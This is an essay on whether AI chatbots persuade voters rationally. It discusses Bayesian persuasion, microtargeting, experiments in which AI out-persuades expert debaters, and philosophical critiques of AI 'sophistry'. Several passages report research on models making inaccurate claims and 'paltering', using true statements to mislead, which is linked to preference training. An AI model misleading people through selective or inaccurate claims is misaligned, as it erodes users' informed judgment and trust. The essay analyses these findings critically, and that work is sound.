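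The prosecutor cannot get more convictions than this from a rational judge. The investigation may raise or lower her belief that a defendant is guilty, but averaged over all possible results, her belief must equal the 30 per cent she started with. She convicts only when her belief is at least 50 per cent, so the share of defendants convicted multiplied by 0.5 cannot exceed 0.3, which gives a maximum share of 0.6. The prosecutor reaches this maximum by designing the investigation so that only innocent defendants get the unfavourable result. He loses no convictions this way because the judge would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

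He benefits because the judge has to choose between two verdicts. If she could respond in exact proportion to the probability of guilt, for example by setting a fine, the stronger and weaker results would balance out and he would gain nothing on average. A referendum voter is in the judge's position because she has to vote yes or no however uncertain she is.

The judge convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so 70 of her 100 verdicts are correct. She would also have been right 70 times if she had heard no evidence and acquitted everyone. By her own measure, the investigation has not helped her, and it has led her to send 30 innocent people to prison.

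The prosecutor has not rationally manipulated the judge in Breakey's sense, because he suppressed nothing and she had no innocent expectations for him to exploit. Anna knew an awkward fact and kept it to herself, whereas the prosecutor chose an investigation that would not produce one. The innocent defendants have the strongest complaint against him, but the judge also has one if his job was to help her find the truth. Disclosing one's aims and methods would have answered many of Bob's objections, but the prosecutor was open about his and still had the advantage of deciding what anyone investigated.

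The result depends on demanding assumptions, most importantly that the prosecutor commits to an investigation and can't hide or distort what it finds. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, defends this assumption for American courts by pointing to *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 Supreme Court decision that requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the accused. Outside the courts, a public rule can have the same effect. A school that announces how it will grade its students has committed itself, even if it already knows their abilities.

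A campaign usually has no such duty. It can commission five traffic studies and publish only the two it likes, and a voter who suspects this should discount them as she would discount the three heads. The model fits better when a campaign announces one study in advance and promises to publish whatever it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the model to a lobbying group that funds studies to influence a well-meaning politician. Even a campaign that keeps this promise could choose the study's question to suit its own interests.

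Economists have relaxed some of the other assumptions. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) looks for investigations that work well for a new prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is, facing an experienced judge who does. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, connects the model with persuasive AI but doubts that anyone could list all the relevant states of the world in most real cases. The prosecutor's case has only two states, guilt and innocence, but a driving charge has many possible effects, so the figure of 60 per cent doesn't forecast what a campaign could achieve. The example does prove that a persuader can gain by choosing the evidence, even when he tells no lies and the listener makes no mistakes.

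### Fitting the reasons to the listener

The prosecutor has one judge to convince and knows exactly what would convince her. A campaign with personal data about each voter is a little closer to his position. Mitchell and Douglas note that it can tailor its message to an audience, as Mills's politician does, and can also use a platform's algorithms to find the audience that best suits its message. Either way, the campaign chooses what people hear based on what is likely to persuade them.

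The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Mitchell and Douglas cite Matz and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that advertisers could build psychological profiles from people's Facebook "Likes" and use them to show more effective advertisements. They also cite Haenschen's study of microtargeted Facebook advertisements before the 2018 midterm elections in Texas. Overall, the advertisements barely changed turnout (−0.04 percentage points), but those about abortion services raised it by 1.86 points among women in competitive districts. That effect is large enough to notice in a close race, but it appeared for only one issue and one group, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Tappin and colleagues found in 2023 that the benefits of microtargeting were very limited and depended on context.

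Language models make personalisation easier because they can write a new argument for each reader. Salvi and colleagues tested personalisation in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 by giving a model personal information about the people it debated, and later studies have found smaller gains from personal data. If the average gain is small, tailoring is less likely to swing a referendum. But the voter who never heard about her brother's permit would have the same complaint even if the campaign's method failed on everyone else, because she objects to what the campaign did to her.

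These experiments also measure whether people changed their minds or turned out to vote, not whether the tailored reasons gave them a better or worse picture of the issue. Tailoring can do either. When the voter asked about her brother, a general leaflet about air quality would have been useless to her. Good doctors and teachers also choose reasons to suit the person they are talking to. But tailoring can give the voter a worse picture if the campaign uses her data to find out which drawbacks would put her off and then avoids mentioning them. As with Mills's politician, the test is whether the chatbot would have brought up the exemption rules if they had been simpler.

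Personal data can also reveal a listener's existing mistakes. In one of Gorin's examples, Jacques firmly believes that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the most powerful arguments against God's existence that he can find. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. Whatever one thinks of the arguments, James relied on Jacques's terrible conclusion about what would follow if they were right, and did not mention it. A campaign could do the same with far less at stake. If it learned that a voter wrongly believed her rail fares would fall too, it could tell her true things about public transport without correcting her mistake.

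Tailored messages can also give different groups conflicting impressions. Suppose the council will spend 40 per cent of the revenue from the charge on buses and 40 per cent on repairing roads. The campaign tells bus passengers about the new buses and drivers about the repairs. Both messages are true, but each group overestimates its share of the money. Anyone who read both messages would notice the problem, but the campaign has sent each voter only one.

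### Opposing advocates

Campaigners can defend all this by saying that advocacy is always selective because nobody can give every reason, that everybody knows what campaigns are for, and that the other side will supply what they leave out. Courts work on this principle. According to Yudkowsky, their theory is that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and that one or the other will have a motive to present each piece of evidence.

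The defence has some force. If each campaign gives the voter the five of the ten considerations that favour its side, she ends up at 50 per cent, where the full evidence would have put her, without either campaign having to be fair. For a well-publicised referendum with two competent campaigns, this is a good reason not to accuse a canvasser of wrongdoing just for arguing his own side.

However, the voter has to hear both sides, so it matters a great deal who controls which arguments reach her. If the no campaign can afford to tell her only two of its five considerations, she ends up at odds of 8 to 1 again, or 89 per cent, just as she did when she heard three reasons from one side.

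To respond, the no campaign also has to know what the chatbot told the voter. A journalist can attend two of a politician's rallies and compare the speeches, but the no campaign will never see the chatbot's answer about the exemption. It can tell the voter about the permit only if it happens to raise the subject itself. If it does so in a leaflet for everyone, most readers will skip that paragraph because they have no disabled relative.

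Some facts help neither campaign. Suppose the cameras that enforce the charge would also store a record of every journey, and the no campaign wants an even larger camera network to catch speeding drivers. Neither side then has a motive to mention the records. Opposing advocates are most likely to bring out all the evidence when a question has only two sides, as a verdict does, but many political questions have more.

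Opposing advocates can even make things worse when the evidence is lopsided. If eight of ten considerations favoured a claim and two counted against it, the full evidence would put the probability above 98 per cent. A listener who started at 50 per cent and heard two from each side would stay there. Mitchell and Douglas describe a similar result in a climate change experiment by van der Linden and colleagues. Some participants were told that 97 per cent of climate experts accept that humans are causing climate change, and were also shown a petition against this view signed by 31,000 supposed scientists. The two pieces of information cancelled out, and the participants' estimate of the scientific consensus did not change significantly.

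The defence also assumes that listeners recognise an advocate. In Breakey's example, a buyer might expect a friend who sells cars, but not a stranger in the same showroom, to tell her frankly about a model's faults. Many people expect similar frankness from a general-purpose assistant. If its deployer has quietly instructed it to favour the charge and leave out the permit, the voter doesn't know she is listening to an advocate, so she has no reason to look for one on the other side.

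## Arguments too numerous or skilled for the listener to check

A voter who knows that the yes campaign's chatbot is an advocate can allow for its choice of reasons. She still has to judge, as fast as the chatbot writes, whether each reason is true and whether it supports the driving charge. In recent experiments, AI systems made dozens of factual claims in about a quarter of an hour, and listeners could hardly tell which were accurate. If the voter can't tell either, bad reasons might have persuaded her just as easily, even if all the reasons she heard were good.

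### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The researchers instructed the persuading systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information.

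The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to some of the world's best debaters. One group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

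| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved listeners, compared with the control group | Points by which AI did better |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among listeners who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. This difference was somewhat larger among listeners who knew less about the issue.

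Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards, when each group is compared with the AI in its own experiment. The researchers also made the AI write at roughly a debater's speed and length, taking a minute and a half to write about 55 words instead of producing almost 300 within a second. This slower, briefer AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

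In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate part of a real £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 listeners from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, leaving AI ahead by 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Effects that fade this much matter most when people decide soon after the conversation,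 as in the last week before a referendum.

### More claims, and more false ones

The instruction to persuade with information came from a larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), in which 76,977 adults in Britain talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. The models used one of eight strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and the kind of canvassing that worries Marshall both worked less well than that basic instruction. Personalising the arguments added less than one point.

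The best predictor of persuasion was information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness among all conditions tested.

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate overall. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78 per cent were accurate. By these figures, the instruction to use facts raised the number of accurate claims per conversation from seven or eight to at least fifteen,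 but it also raised the number of inaccurate ones from about two to nine or more.

The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The models apparently became less accurate because they made so many claims. A campaign that wants a persuasive chatbot can therefore end up with a less truthful one without asking it to lie.

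Lin, Rand and colleagues studied persuasion about candidates instead of policies in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2025. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages before the 2024 election with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure, which is closer to the voter's referendum, moved people by more than ten points.

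Researchers ran further experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants respectively, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Supporters of the opposing side moved by up to ten points. In The Star's *Studies* (2025), Rand says roughly one in ten respondents in these two countries changed their answer about how they would vote. Factual information was again among the best predictors of persuasion. The researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

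### Soundness or sheer number

The inaccurate claims matter even when the voter's reasons are sound, because listeners' responses to them show how well listeners can recognise a sound reason. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked listeners whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and the answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion and with listeners' sense of having learned a lot.

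Suppose the chatbot makes 37 claims to the voter in 14 minutes, which was about average for an AI working at full speed. All 37 are true and support the charge, and she decides to vote yes. If she would have made the same decision even if ten of the claims had been false, is she responding to the reasons at all, as Mitchell and Douglas's third condition requires?

A listener can recognise a reason and act on it even if false claims would also have convinced her. A woman recognises her sister at the station even though she would also have waved to an identical twin. Similarly, someone who reads in the timetable that a night bus leaves at four has a reason to wait at the stop, and acts on it, even though she would also have believed a misprint. If recognising a reason required being able to detect every convincing falsehood, hardly anyone could learn anything from a newspaper or a doctor.

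The case is different if the number of claims convinced her. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three ways in which more claims might persuade more people, and their data do not show which is right. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. In either case, the voter changed her mind because of reasons she recognised, such as her brother's exemption. The third possibility is that people treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. If the voter did that, the same number of irrelevant facts might have worked just as well, and the campaign did not rationally persuade her.

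Some of the results count against the idea that people respond only to the number of claims. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, so they must have made fewer than five. The slowed AI made about twelve and was no more persuasive, so each of the debaters' claims apparently had more effect. The effect of the AI's long, rapid messages also faded no faster than that of the humans' shorter ones, although the estimates are too uncertain to put much weight on this. We might expect faster fading if the AI's messages kept people from examining its case closely, because people who change their minds that way tend to change back sooner.

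The fact-checkers in the experiments also assessed only whether claims were true, but a sound reason must support the conclusion too. The voter can't tell offhand how many buses the revenue would pay for, but she can see that more buses would help someone who travels by bus. She may therefore be good at judging whether a claim supports the charge but bad at judging whether it is true. An experiment could test this by giving some listeners true and relevant facts, and others an equal number of true facts that have little to do with the conclusion.

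Checking all 37 claims herself would take her nearly two hours, at three minutes each. She could check five at random, but if one claim in five is inaccurate, as in the 2025 experiments, she has a 33 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong (0.8⁵). She will have to rely on the campaign for most of what she hears.

Because the voter cannot check all 37 claims, the campaign has a responsibility to her that it would not have to a listener who could. Suppose nobody at the campaign tested the chatbot's accuracy, but all 37 claims happened to be true. The campaign may have rationally persuaded the voter and still wronged her, because it risked giving her false beliefs and she could not see that risk. A surgeon who never counts the swabs is likewise careless even when he leaves none inside the patient.

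It is less clear that the campaign should slow its chatbot down. Slowing the AI in the 2026 experiments reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, so a campaign has an obvious motive to leave it at full speed. But listeners also felt they had learned less from the slower AI, and they may have been right, since it told them fewer things. A fast chatbot that told the voter which three of its claims mattered most would probably serve her better.

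### When a convincing argument is no longer a sign of truth

Listeners could respond to all this by becoming more suspicious, but suspicion has a cost even when the argument they hear is sound. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, published in volume 39 of *Philosophy & Technology*, begins with two claims about the future. One is that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and the other is that technical problems in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. The paper argues that arguments from these systems would then undermine our warrant for beliefs we form through argument, producing "pervasive undercutting defeat". Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

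1. Finding an argument convincing gives someone a reason to believe its conclusion only if convincing arguments favour true conclusions more often than false ones.
2. Very persuasive but unreliable AI systems can produce convincing arguments for false conclusions almost as easily as for true ones.
3. Listeners cannot tell these arguments apart by how convincing they are.
4. So when a listener knows that an argument may have come from such a system, finding it convincing gives her little or no reason to believe its conclusion.

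The loss could be large. Suppose a human advocate can make a convincing case for 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. A listener who thinks a claim is 50 per cent likely to be true, and then hears a convincing case for it, should raise her estimate to 80 per cent. Now suppose an AI system can make a convincing case for 95 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones. If she hears the case from the AI instead, she should raise her estimate only to about 51 per cent, even though she may find the AI's case more convincing than the human's.

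A voter who learns that the chatbot could have made an equally good case against the charge loses some of her reason to believe its case for the charge, even if that case was sound. Honest persuaders suffer too, because when Maya brings Frank her air readings, he can now reply that anyone can get a convincing sheet of figures from a machine.

The paper also warns that persuasive AI could intensify motivated reasoning, in which people look for support for what they already want to believe. Frank could ask a chatbot for the best case against the charge and get one far better than the case in the club's newsletter. If he distrusts AI only when it disagrees with him, he will become more confident whatever the evidence is.

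Undercutting matters less when people can see why an argument works. If the chatbot shows the voter the clause that exempts disabled drivers, she can read it, so her evidence is what McGrath calls transparent, and it makes no difference how persuasive the chatbot would have been about something else. Short arguments from things people already know are also fairly safe. The danger is greatest for long arguments that depend on unfamiliar facts, and much of what people need to know about traffic policy involves arguments of this kind.

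More truthful AI would also help, and it seems possible. Some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, although others were far less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models on selected earlier conversations. This raised the share of accurate claims by almost five percentage points and left the models about as persuasive as before.

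But truthfulness would not completely remove the undercutting, because a system that makes only true claims can still choose the ones that suit its side. Its arguments would be evidence that its side is right only if the system were also less convincing when its side was wrong.

### Moral arguments

Anyone can check a claim about bus times against the timetable, but moral philosophy usually has no equivalent. Philosophers test a conclusion against other arguments and their intuitions about cases, and a skilled persuader can influence both.

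This also makes it difficult to train an AI system to be good at moral reasoning. Suppose a developer has its system write moral arguments and pays professional philosophers to grade them. The grades will favour arguments that philosophers find convincing. This works if philosophers reliably recognise good arguments, but if they share a blind spot, training will favour arguments that exploit it, and the graders will not notice. A program can check some mathematical proofs line by line, but checking a moral argument's logic this way would not test its premises, which are what people mostly disagree about.

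Suppose an AI system gives the voter a forty-step argument that she should donate most of her savings to strangers. She checks it carefully and finds nothing wrong. If each step independently has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all forty are right is only about 45 per cent. She can reasonably doubt the conclusion without identifying a mistaken step, particularly if the system could search thousands of arguments for one she could not fault.

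This defence also works against good arguments. A slave owner who could not answer an abolitionist might have said that there must be a mistake somewhere, and many people have avoided moral criticism in roughly this way. The voter could ask the system for a shorter version of the argument, which would help because fewer steps leave fewer places for a mistake. She could also ask it to argue for the opposite conclusion. If it does this equally well, its ability to convince her is a poor guide on this question, but if the opposing case is obviously weak, she has more reason to take the original seriously. Even then, she can wait before doing anything drastic, such as emptying her savings account.

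### McKenna's reply

McKenna is unconvinced by what he calls the Rationality Argument, according to which the beliefs people form in response to persuasive AI are irrational, or at least less rational than if they had formed them some other way.

McKenna tests the stronger claim, that such beliefs are irrational, by imagining a chatbot that gives someone many good arguments for lower taxes on the rich. She thinks about them and becomes less confident that these taxes should rise. Whatever the right tax policy is, she has adjusted her view to new evidence, and it is hard to see how that is irrational.

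One could object that people often can't assess the evidence themselves, so they have to assess its source. McKenna accepts this, but sees no general reason to trust AI less than people. AI systems make things up and absorb errors from their training data, but people lie, obfuscate and get things wrong too. The objection therefore works only if AI is typically far less reliable than people.

The weaker claim is that AI makes people less rational than they would otherwise have been. McKenna asks what they would do without AI. Few people can work out most issues on their own, and he thinks that working them out alone improves understanding more than rationality. The rest of the time they have to talk to other people. Someone who wants to know why the Gaddafi regime in Libya fell would do well to ask an exceptionally well-informed and trustworthy friend, but such friends are rare, and she would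 do better to ask a language model than an ill-informed friend.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that machine arguments are worthless because a machine wrote them. It does not refute the undercutting argument, which concerns how much a listener should conclude from being convinced, not how often a source's claims are true. Suppose an AI system and a human canvasser are both accurate 81 per cent of the time, but the system can make almost any position look compelling while the canvasser struggles when her side is wrong. A voter should then learn more from finding the canvasser convincing than from finding the system convincing, even though their individual claims are equally reliable.

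McKenna's comparison with humans still helps put the problem in proportion. An elite debater can also argue convincingly for either side, and for centuries people have had to discount what lawyers and lobbyists say. Someone who hears that a chatbot wrote the yes campaign's leaflet should probably trust the leaflet about as much as one written by a very good public relations firm.

### How vigilant people are

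McKenna also doubts that AI will ever become much more persuasive than humans. He relies on research by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and others on epistemic vigilance, people's tendency to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or does not have their interests at heart. On this view, evolution has made humans much less gullible than critics of propaganda and advertising often assume. As evidence, he points out that mass persuasion usually has small effects, if any. Vargiu and Nai similarly put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

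When McKenna wrote, AI seemed to be roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts. The 2026 experiments make it harder to argue that vigilance will keep it at that level, because AI beat expert persuaders who had money at stake and time to prepare. But they do not show that people are gullible. The listeners were paid to sit through the conversation, which an ordinary voter could end, and most of the effect was gone within months. The 2025 finding that facts worked better than appeals to people's values also fits Mercier's view fairly well. People who want evidence before they change their minds are vigilant in one sense, even if they can't verify it on the spot.

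They are less vigilant about accuracy. Looking for signs of bad intentions will help someone notice a salesman who avoids a question, but it won't help her judge whether a polite and detailed statement about bus funding is correct. The inaccurate claims in these experiments mostly resulted from producing so much information, so there may have been few signs of dishonesty to find.

Knowing that someone is trying to persuade them does not fully protect people either. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants in the voter experiments knew that the AI would try to change their minds, and on average it still did. They may have taken its motives into account and still found its evidence good enough, which is often a reasonable way to treat an advocate. But this is safe only if the evidence is accurate, and the 2026 listeners could barely judge whether it was.

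## Persuaders with no view of their own

The chatbots in the 2024 election experiment argued for Harris or Trump, whichever candidate the researchers had assigned them. The yes campaign's chatbot would likewise argue against the driving charge if it were given new instructions. A voter who learns this may feel cheated, even if everything the chatbot told her was sound. She may think an argument should come from someone who believes it, or at least from someone she could talk out of it.

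### Plato on the rhetoricians

In Plato's *Gorgias*, written around 380 BC, Socrates asks Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, what his art can do. Gorgias says it enables a speaker to persuade judges, councils and assemblies. He says he has also gone with his brother Herodicus, a physician, to visit patients who refused medicine or surgery, and persuaded them to accept treatment. He adds that if a city were electing a public physician, a good speaker would be chosen over an actual physician.

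Socrates gets Gorgias to agree that believing and knowing are different, since there are false beliefs but no false knowledge, and that persuasion can produce either. They also agree that rhetoric in courts and assemblies produces only belief, because nobody could teach a crowd about such large matters in a short time. The speaker therefore doesn't need to know the subject, as long as he can make an ignorant audience think that he knows more than the experts. Socrates later compares rhetoric to cookery, which imitates medicine by offering what tastes good. He says a doctor would starve if he had to compete with a cook before a jury of children over which of them understood food.

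The comparison with cookery doesn't fit a chatbot that shows Frank air readings he would rather not see. The point about knowledge is more serious, although Gorgias's own example limits it. Suppose Gorgias explained his brother Herodicus's medical reasons more clearly than Herodicus had, and the patient agreed to surgery because he understood them. The patient would have received sound reasons from a man who knew no medicine, and that man's ignorance would not have harmed him. But he would have been safe because Herodicus had chosen the treatment. Without Herodicus, Gorgias could have argued just as convincingly for the wrong operation.

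### Nothing at stake

McKenna calls his modern version of this complaint the Sophistry Argument. The sophists were Greek teachers who sold skills in argument, and McKenna calls them "arguers for hire", though he admits this may be a little unfair. An ordinary human persuader has "skin in the game" because he is committed either to the truth of what he says or, if he is pretending, to keeping up the pretence. A system without mental states can make neither commitment. ChatGPT will argue on request either that eating meat is wrong or that there is nothing wrong with it.

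Some writers use "sophistry" more narrowly. *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024) uses "sophist" for someone who knows that his argument is invalid or has a false premise, or at least that this is quite possible. McKenna's arguer for hire could give only sound reasons, which would not be sophistry in this sense.

McKenna concedes that having nothing at stake can be an advantage, since people often lie because they have something to gain. But a stake in winning is different from a stake in being right. Maya has both. She wants Frank to vote yes, but he won't trust her again if her readings turn out to be wrong, so she has a reason to check them. She also can't argue for the charge with Frank and against it with the family next door, because they talk to each other. A good judge has no stake in who wins, but her reputation depends on getting the law right.

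The chatbot has neither stake, but the people behind its arguments may have both. The yes campaign wants to win, and it has little to fear from errors that come out later, because it will close its office the day after the referendum. A company that hopes to sell the same model for years has more to lose from such errors.

McKenna's larger worry is that a few companies could dominate the supply of arguments. In a single conversation, the complaint about arguers for hire combines several possible faults. The persuader may not believe what it argues, may not care whether it is true, or may be unable to change its mind. Human persuaders can have any one of these faults without the others, and sometimes nobody objects.

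### Arguing for what one does not believe

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that persuaders in a deliberative democracy should not appeal to reasons they do not accept. Read strictly, this rule forbids too much. Maya has no car and supports the charge because of air quality, but she might tell Frank that it would free up parking spaces for vans. She can sincerely accept that he has a reason to want a parking space even though she doesn't need one. The rule is more plausible when applied to speakers who present a consideration as good while thinking it worthless.

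People can sometimes argue for a view they don't hold without deceiving anyone. A barrister may defend a man she thinks is guilty by pointing out that the witness saw him from eighty metres away in the dark. A philosophy teacher who rejects utilitarianism may make the best case for it in class. Jurors and students don't take these arguments as reports of what the speaker thinks, and English barristers say "I submit" where other people would say "I believe". But if the barrister recommended a restaurant over dinner, her friend would expect her own opinion. If he later found out that the owner was her client, he would have reason to complain, even if the food was excellent.

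The seriousness of insincerity also depends on what the listener wants to know. In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler discuss a man called Smith who seduces Jones by lying about his love for her. Jones is relying on feelings that Smith doesn't have. The voter, who is relying on the bus timetable and the text of the measure, would have little reason to change her vote if she learned that the campaign's press officer secretly opposed the charge.

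A chatbot can be insincere in the ordinary sense only if it has beliefs to conceal, and researchers disagree about whether current systems have any. McKenna assumes that they don't. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of untruthfulness in language models, treats them as agents. *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* describes an earlier program, the "lying machine" of 2010, which stores its beliefs about the world separately from its beliefs about what its audience believes. It works out what the audience ought to conclude and what they will probably conclude, given the mistakes people tend to make. The program can be insincere if "belief" is the right word for what it stores.

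Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, suggests a way to assess such systems without settling the matter. He argues that they invite people to experience their output as if an agent with intentions had produced it, and that even users who don't think the system understands anything experience it this way. If the campaign's chatbot writes "I honestly believe this is fair", the voter is likely to feel that she is hearing someone's conviction. The campaign is responsible for giving her that impression, whatever is going on inside the model. It could easily have the chatbot write instead that supporters consider the charge fair.

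### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word "bullshit" a technical meaning in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. *Frankfurtian Bullshit 2.0* (Robison-Greene, 2025) explains that, in Frankfurt's view, truth-tellers and liars are both concerned with the truth, since the liar has to keep track of it in order to hide it. The bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, and says whatever will get people to believe what suits him. He may therefore say only true things, if those happen to be the most useful.

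McKenna thinks this roughly fits AI persuaders, although they are indifferent in a more literal sense because they have no attitude to the truth at all. A kettle has no attitude to the truth either, so the charge of bullshit must depend on what determines the system's output. *The Polite Liar* (2025) defines bullshit without mentioning mental states, as an assertion governed by its success in impressing the audience rather than by evidence. The paper blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. It claims that the qualities people reward, such as fluency, helpfulness and tone, do not encode truth.

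That goes too far, because someone who knows that an answer is false can mark it down. The training then favours truth as far as the people judging can recognise it, which may not be very far on an unfamiliar subject. *Machine Bullshit* provides some evidence of the problem. It found that this kind of training was associated with greater indifference to truth, including more frequent and more harmful "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead. A fact-checker who assessed each statement separately would miss paltering. The label "bullshit" may also fit some models better than others. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* disputes that it fits ChatGPT and argues that it describes DeepSeek better.

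Someone's willingness to argue either side may show that they are neutral about the conclusion, but it is poor evidence that they don't care whether the premises are true. A debate coach may help one pupil argue for the charge and another argue against it. She doesn't mind who wins, but she would stop either of them from inventing a traffic study. Likewise, a barrister need not care whether her client did it, but she must not knowingly mislead the court. McKenna himself says that most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, so someone who can set them all out helps the rest of us.

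One could test the campaign's chatbot by telling it to argue against the charge. If it uses the same bus figures and air readings and changes only which ones it emphasises, it resembles the coach. If it changes the figures themselves to suit the new side, the voter should worry about the ones she heard, including any that happened to be right.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk thinks people manipulate when they influence someone while disregarding whether their method reveals reasons to that person. On this view, the campaign manipulated the voter if it had the chatbot mention buses only because sentences about buses won votes in trials, even though buses were a good reason for her. This seems right if the campaign never asked whether the sentences were true or relevant. It would be harsh if the campaign had first checked a dozen reasons and then used the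 trials to decide which to mention first.

### When only one side can change its mind

Socrates tells Gorgias that he is "quite as ready to be refuted as to refute", and that being refuted is the greater gain, just as it is better to be cured of an illness than to cure someone else. The yes campaign's chatbot had an answer to all the voter's objections but learned nothing from them, so it can't offer the voter the same readiness to be refuted.

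Sarah Buss describes the manipulator as treating someone else as a character in his own plot. This is a good description of a persuader with no view of its own, because a novelist can let a character raise all sorts of objections without changing the ending.

Whether the voter ends up worse informed is less clear. Suppose that, before anyone offers evidence, the charge is as likely to be a good idea as a bad one. She knows something about the cleaners that lowers the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. The campaign has independent evidence that on its own would raise the odds from even to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Anyone with both pieces of evidence should be at 50 per cent, and the voter is there after the conversation. The campaign is still at 80 per cent, because it learned nothing from her. The next voter will also be at 80 per cent if he started at 50 per cent and heard only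 the campaign's evidence. Socrates would say that she got the better of the exchange. The campaign and everyone who talks to its chatbot after her lose out, because they don't get her evidence.

The voter may still object to how the campaign treated her, though people accept one-sided arguments in other settings. Nobody feels wronged by reading a book, even though its argument can't change in response to the reader. A judge knows that a barrister won't drop her client's case halfway through the trial, whatever the judge asks. But a chatbot that replies "you've made me reconsider" falsely implies that its position could change. The campaign could avoid this by having the chatbot say at the start that nothing the voter writes will change its position.

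Even with this warning, the chatbot, unlike a book, uses the voter's objections to work out what will persuade her. A barrister does the same with a judge's questions, but an opposing barrister is listening and can answer, and a barrister who misleads the court may lose the right to practise. The debate coach has no such rules, but her pupils asked for her help and will face real opponents. The philosophy teacher lectures unopposed, but her students know what the exercise is, can read the critics, and may hear her own objections next week. Roles that everyone understands, an opponent who can reply, and someone who answers for mistakes can each partly make up for the lack of the others. The voter knows from the logo that the chatbot is an advocate, but no opponent is in the conversation, and if one of the chatbot's claims proves false after the vote, she may find nobody left at the campaign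 to complain to.

### Whether the source matters

A defender of the chatbot can say that none of this affects the argument. The clause that exempts disabled drivers is in the measure whether Maya, a barrister or a piece of software points it out, and the voter would be making a mistake if she dismissed the point because of where she heard it. The defender is right on this point. A persuader's faults don't make a sound reason bad, and the voter can resent the campaign and still act on what it told her.

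Judging an argument without judging its speaker works best when the argument depends on logic or on facts the listener already knows. Many other arguments rest on data she must take on trust, so she also has to judge the speaker, including whether he uses the data in a way that prejudges the issue. McKenna adds that some theories of trust treat relationships between people as central, so they don't obviously extend to AI, although other theories may.

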